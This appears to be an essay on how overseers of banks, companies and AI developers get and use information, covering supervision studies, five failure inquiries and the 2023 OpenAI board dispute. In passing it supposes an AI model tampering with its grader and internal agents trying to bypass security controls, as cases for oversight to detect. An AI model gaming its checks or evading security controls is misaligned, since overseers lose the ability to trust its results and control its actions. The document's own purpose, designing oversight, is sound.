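Besides examining a bank's books, Italian inspectors can order it to reclassify a loan and can impose sanctions, which may bar directors from holding office. After an inspection, directors were more likely to leave the board, and banks hired more staff for their control units. Access let the inspectors find the bad loans, but their power to correct the books probably explains why the effect came so fast. Gujarat's extra inspectors also had access to the factories, but the regulator seldom followed up on what they found, and pollution barely changed.

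A study of Portugal suggests that the effect of inspections can be narrow. After the country's bailout, special inspections in 2012 and 2013 examined loans at its eight largest banks. Bonfim, Cerqueiro and colleagues (2023), in *On-Site Inspecting Zombie Lending*, found that an inspected bank became 20% less likely to refinance "zombie" firms, which survive only because a bank keeps lending to them. Banks do this to avoid admitting that an old loan is lost, so they no longer had a reason to do it once inspectors made them recognise the loss.

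But a 2020 version of the paper adds that the banks changed their lending only in the sectors that inspectors had examined. They could still hide losses in other sectors, and apparently did. Fung and colleagues found the opposite among auditors, whose work improved even for clients whose audits the inspectors could not examine. One possible reason is that the PCAOB returns regularly, while the Portuguese banks may have regarded the inspections as a one-off. Eight banks in the middle of a national crisis are also weak evidence of how banks behave in ordinary times. Still, if an evaluator examined one training run, an AI developer might likewise fix only that run.

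Demartis (2026) compared supervisors' on-site inspections and off-site reviews of commercial property loans at large euro-area banks between 2020 and 2024. After on-site inspections, banks put aside more money against these loans and kept doing so. After off-site reviews, which are less intrusive and reach more banks, the improvement was immediate but soon faded. Supervisors may have chosen different kinds of bank for the two activities, so the difference between their effects is less certain than the finding that both had some effect.

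Supervisors in Brazil used software to help them find problems in banks, and followed up on its results without sending inspectors to the premises. Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik, in *The Disciplining Effect of Bank Supervision*, found that this follow-up led banks to reveal inconsistencies in the credit risk they had reported and to lend less to weak borrowers.

### When the examiners leave

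In 1983 the office that supervised savings and loan associations, or thrifts, in Texas and several neighbouring states moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Most of its examiners refused to move, and Bank Director reports that 37 of the 48 people in the supervision department left, leaving two field agents to cover almost 500 thrifts. If each examination took both agents two weeks, visiting every thrift once would have taken about 19 years. In 1986 officials in Washington sent 250 staff from other districts to examine thrifts for six weeks.

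Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, found that the thrifts took advantage of the gap by making riskier loans, growing faster and relying more on low-quality capital, which raised their odds of failing. The failures also cost more, partly because supervisors took longer to close thrifts that were already insolvent.

Kandrac and Schlusche found none of these patterns in otherwise similar institutions that had a different supervisor. The 1986 collapse in oil prices, which damaged much of the Texan economy, would have hurt those institutions too, so it probably doesn't explain the patterns. But the episode is still a single event, during an unusually turbulent period for thrifts.

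The supervisors' legal powers had not changed, so they could still demand any loan file and close an insolvent thrift, but almost nobody was left to do either. Access and the threat of sanction therefore both depend on staff. The cuts that American bank supervisors began in 2025 are much smaller than the loss of 77% of a department, so the thrifts' experience is a warning about the direction of the effect but a poor guide to its size.

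Distance can matter even when the examiners stay in their jobs. The OCC, which supervises national banks, has had more than 60 field offices (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2017, *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks' Risk Taking?*). In *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021) used the OCC's closure of some of these offices to test whether local examiners' better knowledge of a bank outweighs the risk that they become too lenient with it.

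Banks whose supervising OCC office had closed paid out more cash, borrowed more and lent more than similar nearby banks did at the same time. Having supervisors nearby therefore seems to have done more good than harm. The OCC did not choose which offices to close at random, but the comparison with nearby banks rules out many differences in the local economy as explanations.

In a separate study, *The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior*, Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage reached similar results and found that the affected banks had larger losses and failed more often in the crisis of 2008–09. They also found some evidence that nearby supervisors helped by making banks recognise losses sooner, restricting large payouts, and giving advice that raised banks' returns for the risk they took. Seeing more is therefore only part of the benefit of being close. This gives some support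 to keeping evaluators inside an AI developer, but mainly if they or somebody they report to can act on what they learn.

Of these studies, *The Value of Regulators as Monitors* (Bisetti, 2019) comes closest to isolating the effect of information. It examines an unexpected cut in the Federal Reserve's off-site supervision of small banks, which reduced how much the banks had to report but left examiners' powers to punish unchanged. The affected banks' market value fell by 7% relative to the book value of their equity. Bisetti attributes the fall to managers taking more for themselves and to banks spending more on internal monitoring that the Federal Reserve had in effect been doing for them. Investors could also read such reports, so part of the fall may reflect their own loss of information.

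These studies give little support to companies' common complaint that supervision is expensive. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* compares banks that get more of supervisors' attention with similar banks that get less. The banks that got more attention held safer loans and suffered less in downturns, but did not grow more slowly or earn lower profits. The result may not carry over to AI developers, because a delay of a few weeks can matter far more to them than to a bank.

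### Banks that measure their own risk

International rules let large banks use their own models to estimate how risky their loans are. The lower the estimate, the less capital a bank must hold. *The Limits of Model‐Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) uses the introduction of this approach in Germany in 2007 to compare banks' predictions about individual loans with how those loans turned out.

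Banks systematically understated the risk. In a 2016 version of the paper, actual default rates exceeded the banks' estimates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. In a portfolio of 10,000 loans, that means 50 to 100 more defaults than the bank had told its supervisor to expect. Some of the error could have been bad luck, because the financial crisis began soon after the new rules took effect. But bad luck does not explain why the understatement was larger at banks that gained more from it. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans in question, a sign that their loan officers knew the true risk.

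A second study concerns banks' trading losses. A bank reports a figure, called value at risk, that its losses should exceed on only one trading day in 100. If the bank is honest and its figure is accurate, its losses should exceed that figure less than once, on average, in a quarter with 63 trading days. If losses on different days are independent, the chance of four or more such days is about 0.4%. An outsider who sees four such days in a quarter can therefore tell that something is probably wrong with the bank's model without ever seeing the model.

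Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) counted these breaches in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*. Banks had substantially more of them in the quarter after their capital fell, when a low risk figure was most useful to them. In the paper's first draft, a fall in capital of one standard deviation was followed by three times as many breaches. The study's main difficulty is that bad markets can cause both low capital and surprising losses. The researchers addressed this by using the capital rules. A bank's capital charge rises in steps as its breaches over the past year accumulate, so the gain from understating risk changes abruptly at certain counts. The pattern of breaches fitted those changes in incentive.

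These results agree with the theory of unchecked reports, in which a report becomes less informative as the sender's interests diverge from the receiver's. They are harder to attribute to poor access. German supervisors had to approve a bank's model before the bank could use it, and the loan data that exposed the understatement came from the central bank's own register. But the supervisors could not yet see which loans would default, because defaults usually come long after a bank rates a loan. The penalty in the trading rules also comes late, so a bank that is desperate for capital this quarter may accept a higher charge next year.

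AI developers face a similar temptation when they assess their own models, since a reassuring risk report lets them release sooner. The bank studies suggest that overseers could catch developers who give in to it by requiring predictions that can be proved wrong. Suppose a developer predicted that its internal agents would try to bypass a security control in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks. An overseer with the complete logs could later count the attempts, as Begley and colleagues counted breaches. If the developer's forecasts were usually too low, the overseer would know to distrust the next one. This would not work for a catastrophe that has never happened, because there would be no outcomes to count.

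### What directors know, and what they ask

Managers control most of what reaches the board, so outside directors might know little more than the public does. *What Do Independent Directors Know?* (Ravina and Sapienza, 2010) infers what directors know from their personal trades in their own companies' shares. If directors who buy these shares regularly do better than the market, they probably know something that other investors don't. Executives' trades serve as a benchmark for how much there was to know.

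Independent directors earned substantially more than the market on their share purchases, and over most time horizons they earned nearly as much as executives of the same company. Audit committee members earned more than other independent directors. They see more of the company's accounts, although companies may also appoint their sharpest directors to the committee. The gap between directors and executives was widest in companies with the weakest governance, where shareholders most needed a well-informed board.

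In an earlier version of the study, Ravina and Sapienza found that independent directors also sold profitably before bad news and around restatements, in which a company corrects its past accounts. So some directors seem to have known of trouble and protected their own savings. Ignorance would be a weak excuse for these directors, though their trades do not show whether they also tried to fix the trouble.

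The method could make directors look better informed than they are, because executives attract more suspicion when they trade and so may avoid using their best information. It also measures only knowledge that affects the share price. A director of an AI developer could trade profitably on next quarter's revenue without knowing that a model had tampered with its grader.

In *When are outside directors effective?*, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) tested whether outside directors improve a company despite knowing less than its executives. They studied companies after American rules forced some of them to add outsiders to their boards. Companies normally choose their own directors, and one in trouble may appoint outsiders for that reason, so a simple comparison would be misleading. The rules largely avoided that problem because a company had to add outsiders whether it needed them or not.

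Adding outside directors improved performance at companies whose business outsiders could easily learn about, and worsened it at companies where information was hard to get. An average across all companies would have hidden these opposite effects. The researchers judged how hard information was to get partly by how many stock analysts followed a company and how well they predicted its earnings. Those measures reflect what outsiders in general can learn, and a director with a good right of access might learn more than an analyst. Companies can also respond to a more independent board by explaining themselves more clearly, so the difficulty of getting information can change.

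The result fits Adams and Ferreira's model, in which an independent board can make things worse if the chief executive stops talking to it. But it fits a simpler explanation equally well, that uninformed directors give bad advice and managers sometimes take it. An AI developer is surely a company of the second kind, since its most important facts are technical, secret and only a few weeks old. Adding independent directors to its board without giving them records, staff and time could therefore harm its financial performance, which is the outcome the study measured.

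*What Do Boards Really Do?*, by Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, examines whether directors ask for more information. It uses minutes of board and committee meetings from eleven Israeli companies in which the state held a substantial stake. Researchers almost never get access to such minutes. An early NBER summary of the same title (2012) covers nine companies, with a year of minutes from each, between 2007 and 2009.

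Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach found that two-thirds of the issues that boards discussed concerned supervising management. Managers presented only one option on 99% of issues. Boards asked for further information or an update on 8% of issues, and disagreed with the chief executive on 3.3%. But each meeting covered many issues, and in 63% of meetings the board requested information, took an initiative of its own, or voted against the chief executive.

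The 8% figure does not prove neglect, because directors who ask for nothing may already have received excellent papers. Minutes also leave out phone calls, and the person who writes them may work for the chief executive, as at Market Basket. State-owned companies in one country may not resemble an AI developer. The 99% figure may be more revealing, because a board that sees one proposal, with the evidence managers have gathered for it, has no obvious reason to suspect that something is missing. Directors who could demand any document would still have to think of asking for it. They would not have to ask if a rule required certain records, such as every incident log from the largest training runs, to be sent to them automatically.

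### Who exposes fraud

If official overseers had the best view of a company, they would presumably discover most of its frauds. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) identified who first revealed each reported fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. The shares below come from a 2007 version of the paper, and the cases they don't cover came to light in other ways.

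| Who revealed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 19% |
| Industry regulators | 16% |
| Media | 14% |
| Auditors | 14% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 6% |

Employees revealed almost as many frauds as the SEC and auditors combined, even though the SEC had subpoena power and auditors had access to the accounts. An employee may come across a fraud during ordinary work, while an investigator first needs a reason to look. Industry regulators also revealed more frauds than the SEC, perhaps because they dealt with the same companies constantly, as bank examiners do.

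After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the share of frauds that people with an official mandate discovered rose from 35% to slightly more than 50%, according to Dyck and colleagues. The act gave auditors and audit committees better information, but the effect of that information cannot be isolated from these figures, because the act also raised the penalties for lying and the scandals that led to it had made auditors more careful.

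Whether people speak up depends on their incentives as well as their access to information. Most employees who know of a fraud have good reason to keep quiet, because they may lose their jobs and friends if they report it. American law offers people who expose fraud against the government a share of the money recovered, and Dyck and colleagues found that such rewards affected who came forward without producing more frivolous lawsuits. They also found that reputation was generally a weak incentive, except for journalists on big stories. This is a concern for AI oversight, which relies heavily on evaluators who care about their reputation, although a specialist evaluator has more reputation at stake than most of the people in the study.

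The sample unavoidably contains only frauds that somebody exposed. If auditors prevent many frauds, or if employees never learn of the best-hidden ones, the table gives a distorted picture of who is useful. The sample also covers a kind of wrongdoing that the law defines fairly well. An accountant who finds a forged invoice knows that it is wrong, but an engineer who finds a strange entry in a training log may not know whether it is worth reporting and may have no reward for finding out.

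## Inquiries into failures at banks and companies

Statistical studies can show only how oversight changes companies on average. Official inquiries can sometimes show what a particular overseer knew on a particular day, because investigators obtain emails and minutes and question witnesses under oath. Five well-documented failures give a fair idea of how often a lack of information is to blame. JPMorgan, Wirecard and Boeing withheld or falsified facts that their overseers needed. The overseers of Silicon Valley Bank and Enron already knew much of what mattered. In all five cases, the overseer had a legal right to most of the information it lacked, or could have withheld its approval until it got that information.

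### JPMorgan's missing report

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. The Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, had placed such large bets that other traders called the man behind them the London Whale. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reconstructed the episode in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

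The OCC had about 65 resident examiners at the bank. According to the subcommittee, the bank never alerted them to the nature and size of the portfolio, whose face value grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012. A monthly report on the office's performance also stopped reaching the examiners early that year, as losses mounted. The examiners did not ask for the missing copies until newspapers reported on the trades.

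The examiners clearly had a right to the report, so the failure was partly their own. They had other warnings too. The office breached its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of the year, and the bank's routine reports recorded some of the early breaches. When the bank told the examiners that it was adopting a new model, which halved the office's estimate of its own risk, they did not challenge it.

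If the examiners had followed up on the missing report in February, they might have questioned the trades before the heaviest buying in March. That could have reduced the loss but probably would not have prevented it, because the portfolio was already large and hard to sell. JPMorgan admitted serious mistakes but denied that its senior managers had meant to mislead anyone. In 2013 it paid American and British regulators about $920 million in penalties.

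An overseer can easily catch a report that stops arriving by keeping a calendar of due dates and calling when one is missed. An evaluator who receives an AI developer's incident logs every month could do the same, but one who receives them only on request would have no due dates to track.

### Wirecard's bank balances

Wirecard's auditor, EY, kept receiving documents, so a calendar would not have helped it. The German payments company claimed to process some of its customers' payments through partner firms, mainly in Asia. The profits supposedly went into escrow accounts, which a trustee held on Wirecard's behalf. According to ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator, the company announced on June 22, 2020, that €1.9 billion of this money was missing.

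Germany's parliament appointed a team led by Martin Wambach, of the accounting firm Rödl & Partner, to examine EY's files. The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report* describes their findings. EY had missed signs of possible fraud in its audits for 2014 to 2016 and had relied on executives' verbal assurances about key questions. In the 2018 audit, Wirecard's data was too coarse for EY to check individual transactions with the partner firms. EY seems to have confirmed the revenue only indirectly, through statements of balances from the partners and the trustee.

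The banks themselves could have supplied much better evidence. EY did not ask OCBC, a Singapore bank that supposedly held large sums for Wirecard, about the company between 2016 and 2018, according to a person quoted in The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years*. A senior auditor at another firm called checking with the bank "equivalent to day-one training at audit school".

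EY came close to discovering the problem in 2016, when the trustee's first reply did not confirm the €150 million that Wirecard had reported. According to The Irish Times (2023), Wirecard's head of accounting told EY that the reply covered only "direct cash", not "trustee cash", and that a second confirmation would surely follow. The trustee emailed one to Wirecard the same day. A senior employee in Wirecard's finance department later told prosecutors that they did not know what "direct cash" meant. Oliver Bellenhaus, a former Wirecard manager, testified in Munich that in later years he forged bank statements and confirmations in the trustee's name.

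In EY's defence, its partner Christian Orth told the parliamentary inquiry that criminals had deceived the firm along with everyone else, according to The National. EY could have written to the banks itself instead of relying on the documents in front of it, which can fool even a careful auditor if they are well forged.

Even a special investigation did not get far without independent evidence. In 2019 Wirecard's supervisory board hired another accounting firm, KPMG, which could neither confirm nor rule out that the disputed revenue was real. The annexes to KPMG's report (2020) include a management representation letter about the escrow accounts, but KPMG needed evidence to check what the managers said.

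The events of June 2020 suggest how useful it was for EY to hear directly from banks. After two Philippine banks told EY that documents about Wirecard's accounts were spurious, Wirecard announced on June 18 that EY lacked sufficient evidence for the €1.9 billion. On June 22 its management board said that the money probably did not exist, as BTW Media recounts, and by June 25 the company had filed for insolvency. A Munich court later voided the accounts for 2017 and 2018 but did not decide whether particular bank confirmations were forged.

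EY could not compel a bank in Singapore to answer, but it could have asked Wirecard to authorise the bank to reply and refused to sign the accounts until it did. If EY had insisted in 2016, Wirecard would probably have collapsed years earlier. Its existing shareholders would still have lost money, but investors would not have lent it a further €1.4 billion in 2019.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had much less reason than EY to expect forgery, because it had authorised some Boeing employees to check Boeing's work on its behalf. The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that a Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, killing 157.

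Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor showed that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. On both flights, a faulty reading made it push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots struggled to pull it up.

Boeing had known for years that pilots might not react in time. According to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the fault in a simulator in 2012, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. Some Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency. Other employees raised concerns about MCAS internally, but the company dismissed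 those concerns or addressed them inadequately, according to AirInsight's (2020) summary of the committee's findings.

Boeing also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know that Boeing had expanded the software to work at lower speeds, where it moved the tail much further. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived these officials.

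The FAA had the legal power to demand the simulator results but did not know they existed. It had delegated much of the work of finding out to people whose careers depended on Boeing, an arrangement the committee called "conflicted representation". Some delegation is hard to avoid, because a few dozen FAA staff supervised about 1,500 Boeing employees who could act for the agency. But an overseer that delegates its inspections also gives up most of its chances to discover by accident something it had not thought to request. Boeing's directors, whom shareholders later sued in Delaware, did not receive regular safety reports.

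If the FAA had known about the slow reaction, it could have required MCAS to compare two sensors, as Boeing's redesigned version does. That might well have prevented the Lion Air crash. Slow action on known information helps to explain the second crash. By then the FAA knew about MCAS, and in December 2018 its own analysts had estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 further fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not change the software. The FAA had told pilots how to respond to the fault, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

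People still dispute parts of this account. Democratic staff wrote the House report, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*. Earlier in 2020, experts appointed by the Transportation Secretary had defended the delegation system and doubted that certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would have made it safer. In 2022 a jury acquitted the only Boeing employee charged with deceiving the FAA. The evidence that the agency lacked important facts is strong, but it is much less certain who meant to deceive it. The House committee also faulted the FAA, finding that the agency had missed its own opportunities to change the course of the aircraft's development, according to Business Jet Traveler.

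In December 2020 Congress required aircraft manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS to the FAA without being asked. British banks have a similar duty to their regulators.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank's main weakness was visible in its public accounts, so supervisors did not need the bank to disclose it privately. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. By the end of that year, the unrecorded losses on the bonds it planned to hold until they matured were about $15 billion, nearly as much as its equity. On March 8, 2023, it announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on March 10. The failure cost the government's deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion,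 according to a report by the Federal Reserve's inspector general, excerpted by beSpacific.

The Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own supervision of Silicon Valley Bank seven weeks after the bank failed. The review, led by Michael Barr, then vice chair for supervision, blamed the bank's managers and directors first. It also concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was as it grew and had done too little about the problems they identified.

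Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, compared with about 10 at similar banks, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*. Supervisors had noted weaknesses at the bank every year since 2020, but issued no formal finding on interest-rate risk until November 2022. They also planned to lower its rating for that risk, but the bank failed before they did. Staff began preparing an informal agreement in August 2022 to make the bank fix its problems, and had not finished it seven months later.

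Thirty-one findings might mean that examiners were alert, or that they were so busy with lesser problems that they neglected the one that mattered. Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor, has said that the Federal Reserve was "distracted", according to American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*. Because the number can be read either way, both supporters and critics of the recent limits on examiners' findings can cite the bank. Both could be right, since an examiner can write too many findings and enforce too few.

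It is also uncertain whether firmer supervision would have saved the bank. According to Barr's review, quoted in Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), higher requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made it more resilient. In 2021, before interest rates rose, the bank could have sold its long-term bonds with little or no loss. By November 2022, selling them would have turned a hidden loss into an actual one, so the delay left supervisors with few good options.

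### Who reviewed the reviewers

In his review, Barr partly blamed lighter rules that the Federal Reserve had adopted in 2019 and a less assertive approach to supervision under his predecessor, Randal Quarles. Bowman, who had voted for those rules, objected that one board member had produced the review and that the others had not examined it before publication, according to Central Banking's *Fed’s Bowman questions Barr’s bank failures report*. ABA Banking Journal's *Fed’s Bowman seeks third-party review of bank failure response* (2023) reports that she later called for an outside review because the internal ones had "not reached entirely consistent conclusions".

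She had some grounds for that complaint. The law firm Davis Polk compared Barr's review with the inspector general's September 2023 report and found the report harsher on supervisory staff. The inspector general did not blame Quarles's approach, and blamed the lighter rules only for the period when the bank had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets. But the Federal Reserve's head of supervision said at the time that the inspector general's findings reinforced Barr's. The American Prospect (2026), a left-leaning magazine, also defends the review, noting that the staff who wrote it had not been directly responsible for monitoring the bank.

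After Bowman became vice chair for supervision, she commissioned the outside review from a consulting firm, Starling Trust Sciences. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* describes Barr's review as rushed and limited in scope, and says that distance from the events allows a more objective judgment. Senators questioned Starling's independence in a June letter to Bowman, writing that the firm "appears to be deeply connected" to Quarles (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Quarles designed the disputed rules, and Bowman voted for them.

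In its first findings, in September 2026, Starling blamed a "culture of risk aversion" and scattered decision-making among supervisors, and rejected deregulation and social media chatter as causes, according to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*. The report only assessed the conclusions of three earlier government reviews, so its findings rested on limited new evidence, as Campbell (2026) explains in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*.

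Starling's second report, released on November 30, drew on interviews with current and former Federal Reserve officials. According to CFi.CN's *美联储报告揭SVB利率风险监管失职根源* (2026), a Chinese financial news item, the report concluded that supervisors had known about the bank's serious weaknesses months before it failed, but that their efforts had not fixed the interest-rate risk. Starling attributed this to persistent problems that no single official or policy had caused. It plans to publish its final report in early 2027.

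The reviewers disagree about why supervisors were slow to act, but none of them blames a lack of access to information. If the lighter rules were to blame, stricter ones might help. If supervisors were afraid to make decisions, they would also need clearer authority and managers who supported them.

### Enron's board

Enron, an energy trader, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and losses in partnerships kept off its balance sheet. Its directors told Congress that managers had deceived them. According to CNN Money's *Enron board* (2002), John Duncan, former chair of the board's executive committee, said that key financial information had not reached the directors and that asking more questions would not have saved the company.

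*The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, lists more than a dozen warnings that Enron's directors received. In February 1999, for instance, Enron's auditor told the board's audit committee that some of the company's accounting was high-risk. The subcommittee concluded that the board "knowingly allowed" high-risk accounting, according to IAS Plus' news item *Role of the board of directors in Enron's collapse* (2002).

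Enron's board let Andrew Fastow, the company's chief financial officer, run partnerships that did business with Enron. He could profit when Enron got a bad deal, so the directors had to approve an exception to the company's code of conduct. They could see the conflict of interest without any further information.

The directors did lack an important figure, the amount Fastow was earning from the partnerships. In 2000 the chair of the board's compensation committee tried to find out. To avoid gossip, he asked a company official about the outside income of all senior officers without naming Fastow. He received nothing, asked again, and eventually dropped the matter. In October 2001 the directors learned that Fastow had made about $45 million from them.

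Few of a director's rights are clearer than the right to know what an executive earns from dealing with the company. Enron's board could have required Fastow to disclose this as a condition of letting him continue. Its members may have feared offending a valued executive, or simply trusted him, and a stronger right to information would fix neither problem.

The directors' defence was still partly true. Enron's own investigation, led by the director William Powers, found in 2002 that managers had withheld important facts from the board. It also faulted the directors for not looking closely enough into what they had been told. If the board had refused Fastow's partnerships in 1999, Enron would have had one less way to hide losses, but it might still have failed, because it had also made a series of bad investments.

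### The five cases by cause

| Case | Main cause | What the overseer lacked | Did it have a right to it? | Would it have changed the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan, 2012 | Information withheld, and warnings ignored | A monthly report and a clear account of the portfolio | Yes | Probably a smaller loss |
| Wirecard, 2020 | False information | Reliable confirmation from the banks | It could refuse to sign without it | Probably an earlier collapse and fewer victims |
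| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Information withheld; before the second crash, slow action | Test results and the software's full reach | Yes, but it had delegated much of the checking | Quite possibly for the first crash, less so for the second |
| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | Information held but not acted on | Little of importance | Yes | Earlier action might have helped; more access probably not |
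| Enron, 2001 | Information held but not acted on | Fastow's earnings and some details of the deals | Yes | Perhaps, if the board had acted on it |

The five overseers fell short at different points. JPMorgan's examiners did not notice that a report was missing, and EY accepted a poor substitute for a bank's answer. The FAA did not know what to ask for, while Enron's director knew what to ask for but gave up. A rule requiring companies to send certain records automatically would have helped the FAA most, but it would not have helped Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors, who needed to decide faster.

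The cases also show why a right to information can matter even when it goes unused. Investigators could hold EY to account because it could have asked the banks and did not. An AI evaluator with no right to see a developer's incident log can always defend not asking for it by saying that the developer would have refused, and this will often be true.

### What case reports cannot show

Inquiries mostly follow disasters, so they describe an unusual group of companies. Suppose that supervisors have found serious problems at 200 of 1,000 banks, that the problems remain unresolved, and that eight of these banks fail, along with two of the other 800. An inquiry into the ten failures would report that supervisors had left serious problems unresolved at 80% of them. The supervisors would look grossly negligent, even though 192 of the 200 banks with such problems survived. Closing all 200 would have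 shut 24 banks that would have survived for every one that would have failed.

The warnings in this example are still useful, since a bank with open findings is 16 times as likely to fail as one without, but they justify a closer look rather than immediate closure. The same question of how often banks with such warnings fail applies to Silicon Valley Bank's 31 findings. Comparing it with similar banks helps, but it would be better to count how many banks have had 30 findings and recovered.

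Hindsight also distorts investigators' judgments. Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975) found that people rated an outcome of a little-known historical event as more likely if they had been told it occurred, even when asked to answer as if they did not know. An investigator who knows that Wirecard's money did not exist will find the phrase "direct cash" alarming, but an auditor with hundreds of other queries to settle might have taken it for clumsy jargon. Investigators can reduce this bias by asking what the overseer's own rules required at the time. Auditors, for example, already knew that they should confirm large bank balances.

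Witnesses also have reasons to slant their testimony. "Nobody told us" is usually an overseer's best defence, so directors and auditors have an incentive to claim that information they had but didn't use was withheld from them. Legislators may prefer to blame a rival party's rules, and an agency reviewing itself may go easy on its leaders. Dated documents from the time are therefore better evidence than later testimony, especially when they record what an overseer asked for.

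Investigators can lack information too. Rödl & Partner's *Bericht über die Ergebnisse des Ermittlungsauftrags* (2021) describes the conditions Wambach's team worked under, which an embedded evaluator would recognise. The team had one month to study a huge number of files on five sealed laptops at EY's Berlin office, between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. on weekdays. They could not download anything or take screenshots. They did not test whether the files were complete, and warned that other documents might have led to different findings. They also followed the auditing profession's rule that undocumented work counts as not done, which could make EY look more careless than it was.

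Cases in which oversight worked are the hardest to study. If an examiner had written to Silicon Valley Bank in 2021 and persuaded it to sell its long-term bonds, the bank might still exist. Nobody would have opened an inquiry, and secrecy rules would have kept the letter from the public. Inquiries therefore cannot establish how often information rights prevent harm. The Italian study of surprise bank inspections is better evidence because it followed inspected banks whether or not they failed.

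All five overseers also had long-established powers. Bank supervisors, for example, already had a legal right to the information they misused. These failures therefore reveal little about overseers without such powers, and Enron and Silicon Valley Bank do not show that access is unimportant for AI evaluators.

Recording near misses is one way to learn more from successes. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report errors confidentially to a system run by NASA, even if nobody was hurt. AI developers and their evaluators could keep a similar record of dangerous faults caught in time, noting who found each one and which log, test or conversation revealed it.

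## The OpenAI board in 2023, and what AI company boards can see now

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four days later it agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board. No parliament or regulator produced a full account of these events, unlike those at Wirecard and Silicon Valley Bank. But many of the participants testified under oath in 2025 and 2026 in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, brought against the company. Their testimony supports the directors' complaint that they learned important things late, though it does not settle whether Altman meant to deceive them.

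The board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled OpenAI's business and was supposed to put its public mission ahead of profit. Altman sat on the board with Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, did not work at OpenAI. Sutskever voted with them to remove Altman. Toner later called Altman the board's "main source of information about the company", according to the interview transcript in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*.

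### What the directors say they did not know

Nobody disputes that OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling the board in advance. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who reported from the courtroom, write that Toner found out from screenshots on Twitter. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the entire board had voiced "extreme concern". Zilis has four children with Musk, who owns a rival AI company, so she was not a neutral witness.

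Altman answered, as quoted in *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, that he had often discussed release plans with the board and that nobody expected much from a low-key research preview. The underlying model had been available for about eight months. When some employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT, the highest guess was 100,000. The *Evaluation* argues that Altman's silence would be clear misconduct only if the board had told him to report such releases, and no such instruction is public.

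That is fair to Altman, but it also shows that the board was in a weak position, because directors would hear about a release only if the chief executive predicted that it would matter. A rule requiring the company to tell the board about every public release would not have depended on his prediction.

The second complaint concerns the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund. OpenAI accepts that Altman legally owned the fund until 2024. Toner says he did not tell the board about his ownership while claiming to have no financial interest in the company. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises reporting by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, also says that directors were surprised to learn of it. OpenAI has said that it put the fund in Altman's name to get started quickly, and that he had no personal investment in it. According to Lopatto (2026), Altman testified that he never received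 money from the fund and held the position only temporarily.

If so, Altman had little to gain from hiding his role. The directors still needed to know about it, because whoever controls a fund can influence which companies it backs, even without taking a share of the profits. According to The Mendocino Voice, Altman also testified that he had fully disclosed his conflicts of interest, but he was answering questions about OpenAI's dealings with companies he had invested in.

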